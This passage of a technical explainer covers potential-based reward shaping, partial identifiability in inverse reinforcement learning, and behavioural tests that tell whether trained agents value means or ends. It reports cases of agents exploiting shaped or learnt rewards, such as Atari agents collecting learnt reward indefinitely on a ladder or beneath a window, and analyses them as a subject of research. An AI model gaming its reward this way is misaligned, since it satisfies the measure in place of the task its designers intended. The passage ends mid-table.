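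When the potential depends only on the state, the term left over from the telescoping sum is −Φ(s). This is the same for every action the agent could take next, so it can't affect the choice. When the potential also depends on the action, the leftover term is −Φ(s, a), and the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. If the potential starts at zero, this correction is unnecessary at first, but it becomes necessary once the agent has learnt a nonzero potential, because the leftover term contains the potential's current value.

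The original experiments had not revealed the flaw. In one of them, an agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and the advice was a reward of 1 for moving right or down. Following this advice is optimal, so a method that distorted the agent's choices in favour of the advice would still appear to work. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the faster learning and showed that advice could lead the agent to settle on a worse policy. When they corrected the error, good advice no longer sped up learning. They proposed instead to bias the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually remove the bias.

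A claim that shaping is potential-based therefore needs checking in the code, even if a paper describes it that way or the agent did well with sensible advice.

### When the agent is not the best policy

The theorem compares policies, but training produces only one, and it is seldom the best. Since shaping preserves the differences in return between policies, an agent whose shaped return is within 0.05 of the maximum also has a task return within 0.05 of the maximum. Such an agent can still behave oddly. In the coin game, the direct route returns 0.818 and the route with the four-step detour returns 0.786, so an agent that fetches a useless coin every time is still within 0.05 of optimal, even if the shaping doesn't change the best policy.

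Conversely, an agent can seem to exploit a bonus that isn't worth exploiting. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained agents in small grid worlds without resetting them to a starting position. In one task, the agent had to get wood and metal from workers and combine them into an axe, for a reward of 100. Some agents also received shaping rewards of 1 for picking up a resource and −100 for dropping it. One of these agents picked up the metal, then kept dropping it and picking it up again until its 100 steps ran out. An agent trained without shaping, in a world where resources were easier to find at first, solved the task in 15 steps.

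The shaped reward does not favour this loop, although it looks like the bicycle case and Co-Reyes and colleagues present it as an example of how shaping biases an agent. They state that only the first pickup of the metal is rewarded. Under the rewards they list, dropping the metal and picking it up again incurs a penalty of 100 and earns nothing. Even without the penalty, the loop would earn zero. No policy that maximised the shaped reward would behave like this, so the agent must have failed to learn something. Perhaps the network had no memory and received only the nearby squares and what the agent was carrying as input, so that a first pickup could look the same as a fifth. This is a guess, but it is the kind of explanation to look for once the reward has been ruled out.

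The penalty may also have cancelled the reward of 100 for the finished axe. An agent in these worlds combines two objects by dropping one onto the other, and the penalty would have cancelled the reward if it applied to that drop. In a separate hunting task, an agent with this kind of reward picked up an axe and then stood still, while an agent with a distance-based reward walked up to the axe and then the deer without touching either. The distance-based reward subtracted 0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal at every step, so it depended on how far away the agent was, whereas potential-based shaping would have depended on how much closer the agent had just moved.

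An unconfirmed account about the video game Pokémon Red raises a similar question. Agents reportedly learned to avoid a building because their reward depended on the total level of their party, the small group of creatures a player builds up. The likely mechanism is that the game's Pokémon Centers contain a computer where the player can store creatures. If the agent accidentally deposited one, the total level would fall and the agent would lose a large amount of reward at once.

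If the reward was the change in total level at each step, it was potential-based, with the total level as Φ and γ = 1. Depositing a creature and then withdrawing it would give a total reward of zero, so an optimal agent would have no reason to avoid the building, which is also where the party recovers its health. Agents that did avoid it had presumably learnt that depositing a creature loses reward, but hadn't stayed long enough to learn that withdrawing it restores the reward. Rewarding only increases in level would prevent the loss, but an agent could then collect reward repeatedly by depositing and withdrawing the same creature.

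Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so even among the policies that a small network can represent, the best one stays the same. However, shaping can change the course of training. With the repaired coin bonus, the agent receives 0.099 at the pickup and loses it only afterwards, through the small penalty on each later step and the final one at the exit. If the critic does not yet predict these penalties, training will strengthen whatever the network computed near the coin. Because the same weights respond to coins in every maze, the effect can spread to mazes where the agent has never been. Further training may correct this, but only in situations that the agent meets often enough.

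### Shaping as a first guess

For simple learners there is an exact account of what potential-based shaping does. Many learning algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each move, *Q-learning* corrects the entry by a fraction of the error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping and starts from some initial table. The other receives no shaping, but Φ(s) is added to every entry in its initial table.

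Given the same experience, both learners make identical corrections. The shaped learner's error includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because it received that amount as a reward. The unshaped learner's error includes the same amount because its entries for s′ are higher than the shaped learner's by Φ(s′) and its entry for s is higher by Φ(s). If the two have made the same corrections so far, their next errors are equal, so their next corrections are too, and this continues for as long as they learn.

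The small example above shows the first two corrections. If the shaped learner's table starts at 0, the unshaped learner's table starts at 0 for A and 0.5 for both actions in B.

| Move | Error of the shaped learner | Error of the unshaped learner |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.45 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| B to Goal | (1 − 0.5) + 0 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. These rules include taking the action with the highest Q-value, doing so with occasional random moves, and the common "softmax" rule, which turns the differences into probabilities. With any of these rules, both learners choose each action with the same probability throughout training, so they are equally likely to have any given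 experience.

For this kind of learner, shaping is only a first guess about which states are promising, and experience gradually overwrites it. A bad guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora points out that if the initial Q-values are below their true values, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high, the learner tries everything, and in deterministic environments the time grows only polynomially. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, because the learner then has nothing left to learn about the values of states.

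Rewarding an agent for entering B need not leave it with a liking for B. In Wiewiora's setting, no one could tell from a complete record of the agent's moves, from first to last, whether the designer had rewarded it for entering B or had only started its table with higher numbers there. Once learning has converged, the agent also behaves like one that had neither the reward nor the higher starting numbers.

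The shaping does change the value estimates. A critic trained on safely shaped reward gives *lower* values to the states that the shaping encourages. Without shaping, the optimal value is 0.9 in state A and 1 in state B. With shaping, it is still 0.9 in A but only 0.5 in B, because the agent has already received the reward for reaching B and that reward will be deducted later. An analyst who took the critic's estimates for the agent's likes and dislikes would conclude that the agent dislikes B, although it goes there every time.

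The equivalence extends to several related algorithms that learn value estimates step by step, but the proof assumes a separate table entry for each state and action. Wiewiora left open what happens when an agent has only a restricted representation of the state, as neural networks playing large games normally do. The proof therefore shows that shaping *need not* leave a trace, but showing that it left none in a particular network would take evidence about that network.

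### What a pass or a failure supports

A shaping reward passes if it is potential-based, the potential is zero wherever an episode stops, and any changes to the potential telescope properly. The best policy for the shaped reward is then also the best policy for the task, and one can work out what it would do in any training environment without mentioning the shaping. If the agent departs from that policy by fetching useless coins, one can't explain this by saying that the reward made it worthwhile. Following the policy perfectly still doesn't show what the agent values. The agent with three responses, which walks to a coin, then the kiosk and then the door, earns the highest possible return in one-coin mazes without representing escape as a goal.

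When the shaping bonus exceeds the task reward at stake, as it did for the boat, successful training should produce an agent that pursues the bonus, so it makes little sense to describe the agent as trying to do the task and doing it badly. We still can't tell from this whether the agent wants the targets or only reacts to them. When the bonus is smaller than the task reward at stake, the best policy is the same as it would be without the bonus, but this conclusion covers only the environments the analyst has checked. The coin bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in mazes with a single coin but changes it when there are spare coins close to the route, so an analyst has to know which mazes the agent trained in and how often they had spare coins.

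Large systems rarely have a single shaping term, and even recent work on potential-based shaping tends to combine it with other components. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines it with an energy-aware treatment of the agent's actions, and the theorem by itself covers only the potential-based part. OpenAI Five's reward also had many terms, and its developers acknowledged that the guarantees did not apply to it. With a reward like this, one has to check each term separately. For each bonus, the code should show whether the agent can earn it repeatedly, whether anything later subtracts it, and what happens to it when the game ends.

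## Recovering a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. Researchers can use it when they have no access to the training reward, or doubt that it describes what the agent values. The method returns the reward that best fits the behaviour, given an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions, and this reward is only one of the things "values" can mean.

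### Working backwards from play

This assumption is the *behavioural model*, a rule that gives the policy an agent would follow for any reward it might have. The simplest rule is that the agent always acts optimally, but then a single slip would rule out every reward under which it counts as a slip. Most methods therefore assume a *soft-optimal* agent, which makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often. Let Q*(s, a) be the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the most common version, the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of an action is

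P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at high β it almost always takes the best action. For a given β, the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their Q-values.

The analyst guesses a reward, computes the Q-values, and calculates how probable the observed actions would be. The analyst then adjusts the reward to make those actions more probable, and repeats this until no adjustment raises their probability further.

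The small environment from the previous section shows what this can achieve. An agent moves from A to B, and from B either to Goal, where the episode ends, or back to A, with γ = 0.9. Suppose it goes from B to Goal 87 per cent of the time. With β = 10, those odds mean that Goal is better than turning back by 0.19. Let x be the reward for entering Goal, y the reward for entering B and z the reward for going back to A. If Goal is the better choice, the difference between the two actions is

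x − [z + 0.9(y + 0.9x)] = 0.19x − 0.9y − z

| Goal (x) | Entering B (y) | Back to A (z) | Difference | Chooses Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.19 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.19 | 87% |

A bonus of 0.1 for B doesn't change the best route, but the agent would lose less reward by turning back, so it would turn back more often. The agent's errors therefore contain information about its reward that perfect play would not. But they don't show whether the agent values B, because a reward of 2 for Goal and 0.211 for every visit to B fits exactly as well as a reward of 1 for Goal and nothing for B. If the analyst doesn't know β, the 0.1 bonus fits too, since an agent with that bonus and β = 19 would also choose Goal 87 per cent of the time. The agent's behaviour shows only that it prefers Goal to another trip round the loop.

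### What unlimited data would determine

More recordings of the same agent in the same environment would not narrow the candidates to a single reward function, because several fit the data however much there is. Researchers call such a reward *partially identifiable*. For several kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions fit.

A soft-optimal policy leaves two kinds of change to the reward undetermined. One is potential-based shaping, which, as the previous section showed, changes the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. The differences between actions stay the same, so the agent's choices do too, whether the agent is perfect, erratic, or follows any other rule that depends only on those differences. The same is true of the *maximum causal entropy* model, a soft-optimal agent that allows for its own future randomness when it evaluates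 an action. Potential shaping therefore cannot be recovered from the policy of any of these agents, provided that the shaping uses the agent's own discount factor. The last two rows of the table are both shaped versions of the first, and the final row uses potentials of about −1.11 in A and −1 in B.

The other change that can't be detected from behaviour moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same. If an action yields a coin half the time, a reward of 0.2 for each coin leads to the same choices as a reward of 0.1 for each attempt.

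In the coin game, the confound between means and ends can be exactly a case of potential shaping. Suppose the designer replaces discounting with a small cost per step and lets every episode run until the agent leaves. In mazes with one coin, the coin bonus then adds 0.1 to every episode, whatever the agent does. The bonus is equivalent to shaping with a potential of −0.1 before the pickup and 0 afterwards, so even the agent's mistakes carry no information about the bonus.

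An optimal policy constrains the reward much less, because it shows only which actions are best, not by how much. Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal is consistent with the policy. If the analyst has only recordings of an optimal agent, the only constraint on the rewards in states it never visits is that they must be low enough that the agent has no reason to go there.

Another kind of data comes from asking a person which of two stretches of behaviour is better. Skalse and colleagues assume that the person compares the total reward in each and makes more mistakes when the totals are close.

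| Unlimited data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping; moving reward between the results of an action |
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with errors | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for unreachable moves |
| Comparisons of fragments, with errors | Only rewards for impossible moves |
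| Comparisons of fragments, without errors | At least the overall scale, and rewards for impossible moves |

Fragments are so informative because they can be very short. When someone compares a single step into B with an empty fragment, their choice shows whether that step has positive reward. Errors help here too, because their frequency shows how large the difference in reward is, but only if they follow the assumed formula and there are enough repetitions to measure their frequency.

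These results assume a finite number of states, which excludes games with continuous positions and speeds. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended the result for soft-optimal policies to continuous states and actions in episodes of fixed length. When the reward depends on the state and action, the policy determines it up to potential shaping and changes that affect only events of probability zero.

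They also studied how quickly the estimate improves when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as coins collected and exits reached. The squared error in the weights falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of recorded episodes. However, their measure of error ignores any combination of weights that the data cannot determine. For example, if every episode includes exactly one coin, the data cannot determine the weight on coins, however many episodes are recorded.

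### When the model of the agent is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how wrong the analyst's model of this process can be before the conclusions fail.

With the Boltzmann-rational model, an analyst can correctly identify the optimal policies whenever the real agent takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of its mistakes. To rank all policies correctly, the analyst can be wrong only about the value of β. If the analyst in the example assumed β = 5 instead of 10, the estimated reward for Goal would be 2 instead of 1, which changes only the scale. If the analyst instead assumes a perfectly optimal agent, the method tolerates no error in how the agent is modelled.

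If the analyst's model of the environment's dynamics is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. Assuming the wrong discount factor can also produce a reward with the wrong optimal policies. A particular method may do much better than these worst cases, but Skalse and Abate show that no small bound on the error holds in general.

They also found that two policies can be very similar even when the rewards behind them are very different, but they note that their proof relies on rewards close to zero. An agent that very slightly likes coins and one that very slightly dislikes them will both act almost at random, so their play will look alike.

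The main worry with a trained network is that its mistakes may have little to do with how much reward they lose. A soft-optimal model could explain the agent that kept dropping and picking up metal only by assuming that it liked the repetition. Similarly, inverse reinforcement learning will return some reward for the coin-game agent with three learnt responses, though that agent represents no goal of the relevant kind. Many developers also deploy a network so that it always takes its most probable action, which removes the errors that made soft-optimal play informative.

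The behavioural model and the reward cannot, in general, both be learned from the same recordings, according to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann cited in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). For example, an agent that maximises a reward behaves just like one that minimises its negative, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't reliably identify the right pair of model and reward.

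Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples whose rewards are already known. The network came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour. An analyst could do the same for the coin game by training many agents on known mixtures of coin and exit rewards. But the network would learn to predict the *training* reward, which may differ from what the agent pursues. Its predictions would also be reliable only for agents produced in the same way as the examples.

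A further difficulty is that people don't seem to discount the future by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is 30. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate show that the best policy for such a person generally can't be identified from this kind of behaviour. Game-playing agents usually have a constant discount factor, so this problem mostly affects rewards learnt from people.

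### When the ambiguity matters

More than one reward can fit the behaviour of a soft-optimal agent, and all of them have the same optimal policies in the environment where the behaviour was recorded. An analyst who only wants to predict the optimal policy in that environment can therefore ignore the ambiguity. But claims about what an agent values are usually meant to cover new situations, where these rewards can have different optimal policies.

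Suppose a hall has two doors. The left door leads to a room with the exit, where leaving gives a reward of 1, and the right door leads to an empty closet, where the episode ends with no reward. With γ = 0.9, going left gives a return of 0.9. If we add shaping with a potential of 0.8 for the exit room and 0 everywhere else, entering the exit room gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and leaving it gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

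There are two ways to write down the 0.72. It can be a reward for *arriving in the exit room*, which depends on the next state, or a reward for *taking the left door*, which depends on the present state and the action. In this maze the two are the same. If someone swaps the rooms, they come apart:

| Reward | Original maze: left / right | Swapped maze: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.90 / 0 | 0 / 0.90 |
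| Shaping for the room entered | 0.90 / 0 | 0 / 0.90 |
| Shaping for the door taken | 0.90 / 0 | 0.72 / 0.18 |

Shaping that depends on the next state is harmless under any dynamics, because its terms cancel wherever the agent goes. A reward fitted only to states and actions absorbs the old dynamics, including the fact that the left door used to lead to the exit room, so an agent trained on it in the swapped maze would walk into the closet. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formulation, the shaping term for states and actions explicitly contains the probabilities of the next state.

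Even if the fitted reward can depend on the next state, the estimate may still be wrong. In the original maze, nobody took the left door and arrived in the closet, so any reward for doing so is consistent with the recordings. Skalse and colleagues show that if the new dynamics differ in enough states, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can be almost anything in the new environment.

A small change in the environment or the discount factor can be enough to change which behaviour a reward favours. Suppose an action finds a coin half the time, and we add 1,000 to the reward for success and −1,000 to the reward for failure. These additions average zero, so the agent behaves as before. If the chance of success rises to 51 per cent, they average 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20, which would outweigh a reward of 1 for the exit. Similarly, shaping with a potential of 1,000 cancels out under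 the discount factor it was built for, but changing that factor by 0.01 leaves terms of about 10 at each step.

Few methods would return such an extravagant reward, since most are biased toward small or simple ones. An estimate may therefore work well in a new environment, but the original recordings can't provide evidence that it will. That evidence has to come from the method's bias toward simple rewards or from tests in the new environment.

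### Narrowing the possibilities

Watching the same agent in several environments helps because shaping that is invisible in one can be visible in another. An agent that values leaving and can see where the doors lead will turn right in the swapped maze, while one that values taking the left door will turn left. Cao and co-authors showed in 2021 that combining data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity for soft-optimal agents. The environments have to differ in the right way, so more halls with the exit on the left would not help.

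Varying the discount factor can also distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour. In the example with A, B and Goal, a reward of 1 for Goal leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 2 for Goal plus 0.211 for B when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.8 and β = 10, an agent with the first reward turns back 2.7 per cent of the time, and an agent with the second does so 0.4 per cent of the time. This method suits trained agents less well than changing the maze, which leaves the network unaltered. Changing the discount factor of a network that doesn't plan usually means retraining it, and the new network may not value the same things.

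Another remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on the state. In the hall, the misleading reward gives 0.72 for one door and 0 for the other from the same state, so this restriction rules it out. Fu, Luo and Levine used this idea in their 2018 method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It learns a reward on states together with a separate shaping term, then discards the shaping term. For the remaining reward to be correct, the task reward must depend only on the state, and the environment must connect the states suitably.

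The example with A, B and Goal doesn't meet the second condition. A reward of 2 for being in Goal and 0.211 for being in B is already a reward on states, so the restriction doesn't exclude it. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to separate means from ends, since a reward on states can express the hypothesis that the agent values being in B.

An analyst comparing two estimated rewards also needs to ignore differences that don't matter. Subtracting one reward from the other, entry by entry, would make the rows of the earlier table look very different. EPIC, a distance between rewards that Gleave and co-authors proposed in 2020, converts each reward to a standard form shared by all its shaped versions, then measures how closely the two forms correlate. The later STARC distances, which Skalse and Abate use, take the environment's dynamics into account and also ignore changes that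 move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. A small STARC distance limits how much reward one can lose by optimising one function when the other is correct.

All four rewards in the table are at a STARC distance of zero from one another, because they rank all policies in that environment in the same order. Zero is the right result for someone who wants to train an agent there, but it also means that we can't tell from this environment whether the agent values B. The distance also depends on the dynamics, so two rewards at distance zero in the old maze can be at the maximum distance of 1 in a new one.

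### Rewards that treat means as ends

People often judge a fragment of behaviour by where it leads. This weakens the case for comparisons of fragments as the best data, which assumed that people judge a fragment by the reward it contains. Someone who watches two clips of the coin game may well prefer the one that ends with the player holding a coin, because the player can now buy the key. A method that treats this preference as evidence of reward will assign reward to coins themselves.

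Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this *conflation* of reward and value, and define it as a mixture. Let r be the true reward and V* the optimal value function. A learnt reward r̂ conflates the two to degree w if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − w)r + wV*

where w is greater than 0 and at most 1. They measure performance by average reward per step over an endless run, so V* here is the total reward the agent can expect from a state beyond what the long-run average would give it.

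The example has three states. In the *common* state the reward is 0, in the *instrumental* state it is −1, and in the *terminal* state it is a large number M. The agent can stay or move. Moving from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent can stay in the instrumental state indefinitely, but moving from it always leads to the terminal state, which always leads back to the common state.

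Take M = 100 and ε = 1/1000. An agent that always moves waits an average of 1,000 steps in the common state, pays 1 in the instrumental state, and collects 100. Its average reward is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.099 / 1.002 ≈ 0.099

This is the best it can do. Staying in the instrumental state for ever gives −1 per step, the worst possible average.

| State | True reward | Value | Learnt reward, w = 0.02 |
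|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 98.80 | 0.996 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.90 | 99.998 |

The value of the instrumental state is almost as high as that of the terminal state, because the agent is one step from collecting 100. Mixing only 2 per cent value into the learnt reward therefore raises the instrumental state's reward from −1 to nearly +1. Under the learnt reward, always moving averages 0.101 per step and staying in the instrumental state averages 0.996. An agent that maximises the learnt reward therefore stays in the instrumental state for ever and gets the worst possible true reward, although the learnt reward for the terminal state is still a hundred times higher than for the instrumental state.

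With these numbers, the failure begins at about w = 0.011. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the same failure.

An agent is also more prone to this failure when it gives more weight to the distant future. With the same learnt reward and a discount factor of 0.999, staying in the instrumental state returns about 996 and always moving returns about 201, so the agent stays. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying returns about 100 and always moving returns about 110, so the agent moves.

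The optimal value function can still be the ideal potential for shaping, as the previous section described, because potential-based shaping rewards the *change* in value. An agent gains when it enters the instrumental state but gains nothing lasting by remaining there. If a learnt reward contains the value itself, the agent receives that value again at every step it stays.

Marklund and colleagues then show how a standard method can produce a learnt reward of this kind. The method fits a reward to people's choices on the assumption that they compare the total reward in each clip. In the alternative model, people add the value of the clip's final state to the reward along the way. Suppose that they compare single moves from the same state s₀, one leading to s₁ and the other to s₁′. The reward for s₀ appears on both sides and cancels, so the log-odds of preferring the first clip are

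V*(s₁) − V*(s₁′)

The method interprets these log-odds as r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′). If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, then with unlimited data r̂ equals V* plus a constant. The method therefore uses the value function as the reward, which corresponds to w = 1. With ε = 1/1000, the agent in the example then gets stuck whenever M is greater than about 1.001. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so they produce some mixture of reward and value, but the example shows how little value is needed to make the agent get stuck.

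As evidence that this happens in practice, Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and co-authors, who trained agents on Atari games using learnt rewards. The agents often received these rewards for reaching states from which they could expect points soon, before scoring any. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learnt reward was high there and the agent could collect it indefinitely.

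In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding and collected learnt reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped at the window and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learnt reward function may also have rewarded almost catching the suspect, which they count as a separate fault.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they expect real learnt rewards to be influenced by value without matching their formula exactly. They suggest that the danger is greatest where the agent can't often revisit states with high reward but can easily remain in or return to states with high value and low reward. They leave a general proof to future work.

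The coin game has both features, since reaching the exit ends the episode and the agent can wait next to the door indefinitely. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, waiting at the door would be more rewarding than leaving if the learnt reward for each step there were just over 1 per cent of the reward for exiting. The hand-written bonus of 0.1 per coin doesn't have this effect, because the agent receives it only once for each coin.

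## Testing the agent where means and ends come apart

Recordings of ordinary play leave several rewards in contention, however many recordings there are. An investigator who can build new levels has a better option, which is to put the agent in a situation where wanting coins and wanting the exit lead to different actions. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the explanations of the behaviour, including dull ones such as "the agent doesn't recognise the new kind of door".
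2. Find a situation in which they predict different actions.
3. Check that the agent is still competent in that situation.
4. Before the agent plays, write down how probable each action is under each explanation.
5. Run many levels with different layouts.

The fourth step matters because people can adjust almost any explanation to fit almost any result afterwards. If an agent fetches a coin it can't use, someone who thinks it only wants to get out of the maze can reply that it was preparing for a second lock. That may be true, but that explanation should be on the list from the start, with its own prediction for mazes where the agent can see that there is no second lock.

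### Two tests in the coin game

In the first test, the exit is open and the coin lies off the path. An agent that wants coins only as a means should walk out, so its probability of detouring for the coin might be 0.05. The probability might be 0.95 for an agent that wants coins as an end or one that collects them by reflex.

Suppose the agent makes the detour. Multiplying the earlier priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 by these probabilities gives 0.02 for means, 0.38 for end and 0.19 for reflex, which add up to 0.59. Then

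P(means | detour) = 0.02 / 0.59 ≈ 0.03

The probabilities of the other two explanations rise to 0.64 and 0.32. This single level provided evidence against the third explanation that a thousand training levels could not. The end explanation is still twice as probable as the reflex explanation because both predicted the detour.

The second test separates the agent that wants coins for their own sake from the reflex agent. The exit is still open, but the coin is now behind a window, and the only route to it is unfamiliar and at first leads away from it. The agent that wants coins for their own sake takes this route with probability 0.8, which allows for some failures to find the way. The reflex agent mostly walks up to the window and stays there, so its probability is 0.1. For an agent that wants coins as a means, the probability is again 0.05.

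| Explanation | Prior | Predicts detour | After a detour | Predicts unfamiliar route | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| End | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Reflex | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

If the agent had made the detour in the first test but ignored the coin in the second, the reflex explanation would have risen to 0.64 and the end explanation would have dropped to 0.29.

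These probabilities are guesses, but control levels can replace some of them with measurements. For example, the 0.05 should be the rate at which an agent that ignores coins walks over one by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar rate by placing an invisible object in small mazes. An agent heading for something else stepped on it about 20 per cent of the time. If we had used 0.2 instead of 0.05, the probability of the means explanation after the first detour would have been 0.12.

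Running many levels also shows whether the list of explanations is adequate. If the agent makes the detour in 60 levels out of 100, none of the explanations fits, because each predicts either about 5 detours or about 95. Bayes' rule would still favour end and reflex over means by a factor of 19²⁰, or about 10²⁵. The agent may, for instance, fetch only nearby coins, and sorting the levels by the coin's distance would show this. The levels also have to differ, because an agent that always takes its most probable action will play the same maze the same way every time, so a hundred repetitions count as one observation.

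### Other ways to pull the explanations apart

Opening the exit makes the coin useless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes a test of this kind, in which a language model moves through a grid one step at a time. When a locked door blocked its way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs.

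The researchers had explained keys and doors in the prompt and had not trained the model on these grids, so a shaping reward for keys can't explain its preference for them. The preference might come from text, where a key usually turns out to matter. When two paths are equally short, choosing the one with the key shows at most that the model uses keys to break ties. Leaving the best path for a useless key is better evidence that it values keys, but the model usually didn't do this.

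An investigator can also remove the *cue*, meaning whatever the agent sees just before it acts. In the coin game, a machine could dispense a coin when the agent stands on a plain tile. Once the agent has had the chance to learn this, it should go to the tile even with no coin in sight if it wants coins, but not if it only has a reflex to the sight of them. The investigator can also do the reverse, keeping the cue and removing the coin, for example by painting a coin on a wall. This test is weaker because a reflex agent should walk up to the picture, but an agent that wants coins might too if it can't tell the picture from a real coin.

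*Trades* against the task show how much task reward an agent will give up for something else. Suppose the agent already holds the key, the exit is 20 steps from the start, and a spare coin lies k steps off the route, reached by turning off at step 10. Fetching the coin adds 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁺ᵏ to the shaped return and delays the exit by 2k steps. At k = 5, the coin adds 0.086 and the delay subtracts 0.078. At k = 6, the coin adds 0.085 and the delay subtracts 0.093. An agent that maximised the shaped reward would go five steps out of its way but not six. An agent that goes twenty steps out of its way either wants coins more than training rewarded them or reacts to them without weighing the delay.

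The last moments of an episode are useful for testing because the intermediate event can no longer help the agent reach its goal. If five steps remain and the exit is fifteen steps away, a coin three steps away is worthless to an agent that only wants to leave. Such an agent may still pick up the coin because it loses nothing by doing so, so the test works better if getting the coin carries a small penalty. The agent must also be able to tell how much time is left. A network with no memory and no on-screen clock can't do this, so it acts as it would in the same position earlier in the episode.

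### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists distinguish goals from habits in animals by *outcome devaluation*. An experimenter trains a rat to perform an action for food, then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat can then perform the action again, but no food follows. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that a rat under goal-directed control should stop, because the outcome has lost its value, while a rat under habitual control should carry on, because nothing has devalued the action itself. The experimenter must withhold the food during the test, since the rat could otherwise learn that the action now leads to something unappealing and stop for that reason.

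Other experiments devalue the food by pairing it with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), animals typically lose their motivation for the food after devaluation, but extensively trained animals often keep taking the action that used to produce it.

In people, long training does not always turn goal-directed actions into habits. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recount five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people by training them far longer than the task required. One also can't infer that an agent acts from habit just because its training method had no planner. Neuroscientists have often identified habits with model-free learning, which involves no planning, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for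 Human-like Agents* (2026) points to more recent accounts that tie habits to repetition instead.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for trained agents but have not run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalue the outcome. The experimenter could set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or, with a language model, tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent would get no feedback during the test. They warn that agents can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about the mechanism. They would therefore rely mainly on interventions inside the network.

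An investigator could devalue two different things in the coin game, using a separate copy of the agent for each. The investigator repeatedly places one copy at the kiosk with a coin, which the kiosk takes without giving anything in return. The investigator hands coins to the other copy, so it doesn't have to walk to them, and each coin carries a penalty of 0.2, small enough that the exit would still be worth the penalty for a coin. Both copies then play ordinary mazes with their weights frozen.

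| Explanation | After the kiosk stops selling keys | After coins carry a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Stops collecting coins | Keeps collecting coins |
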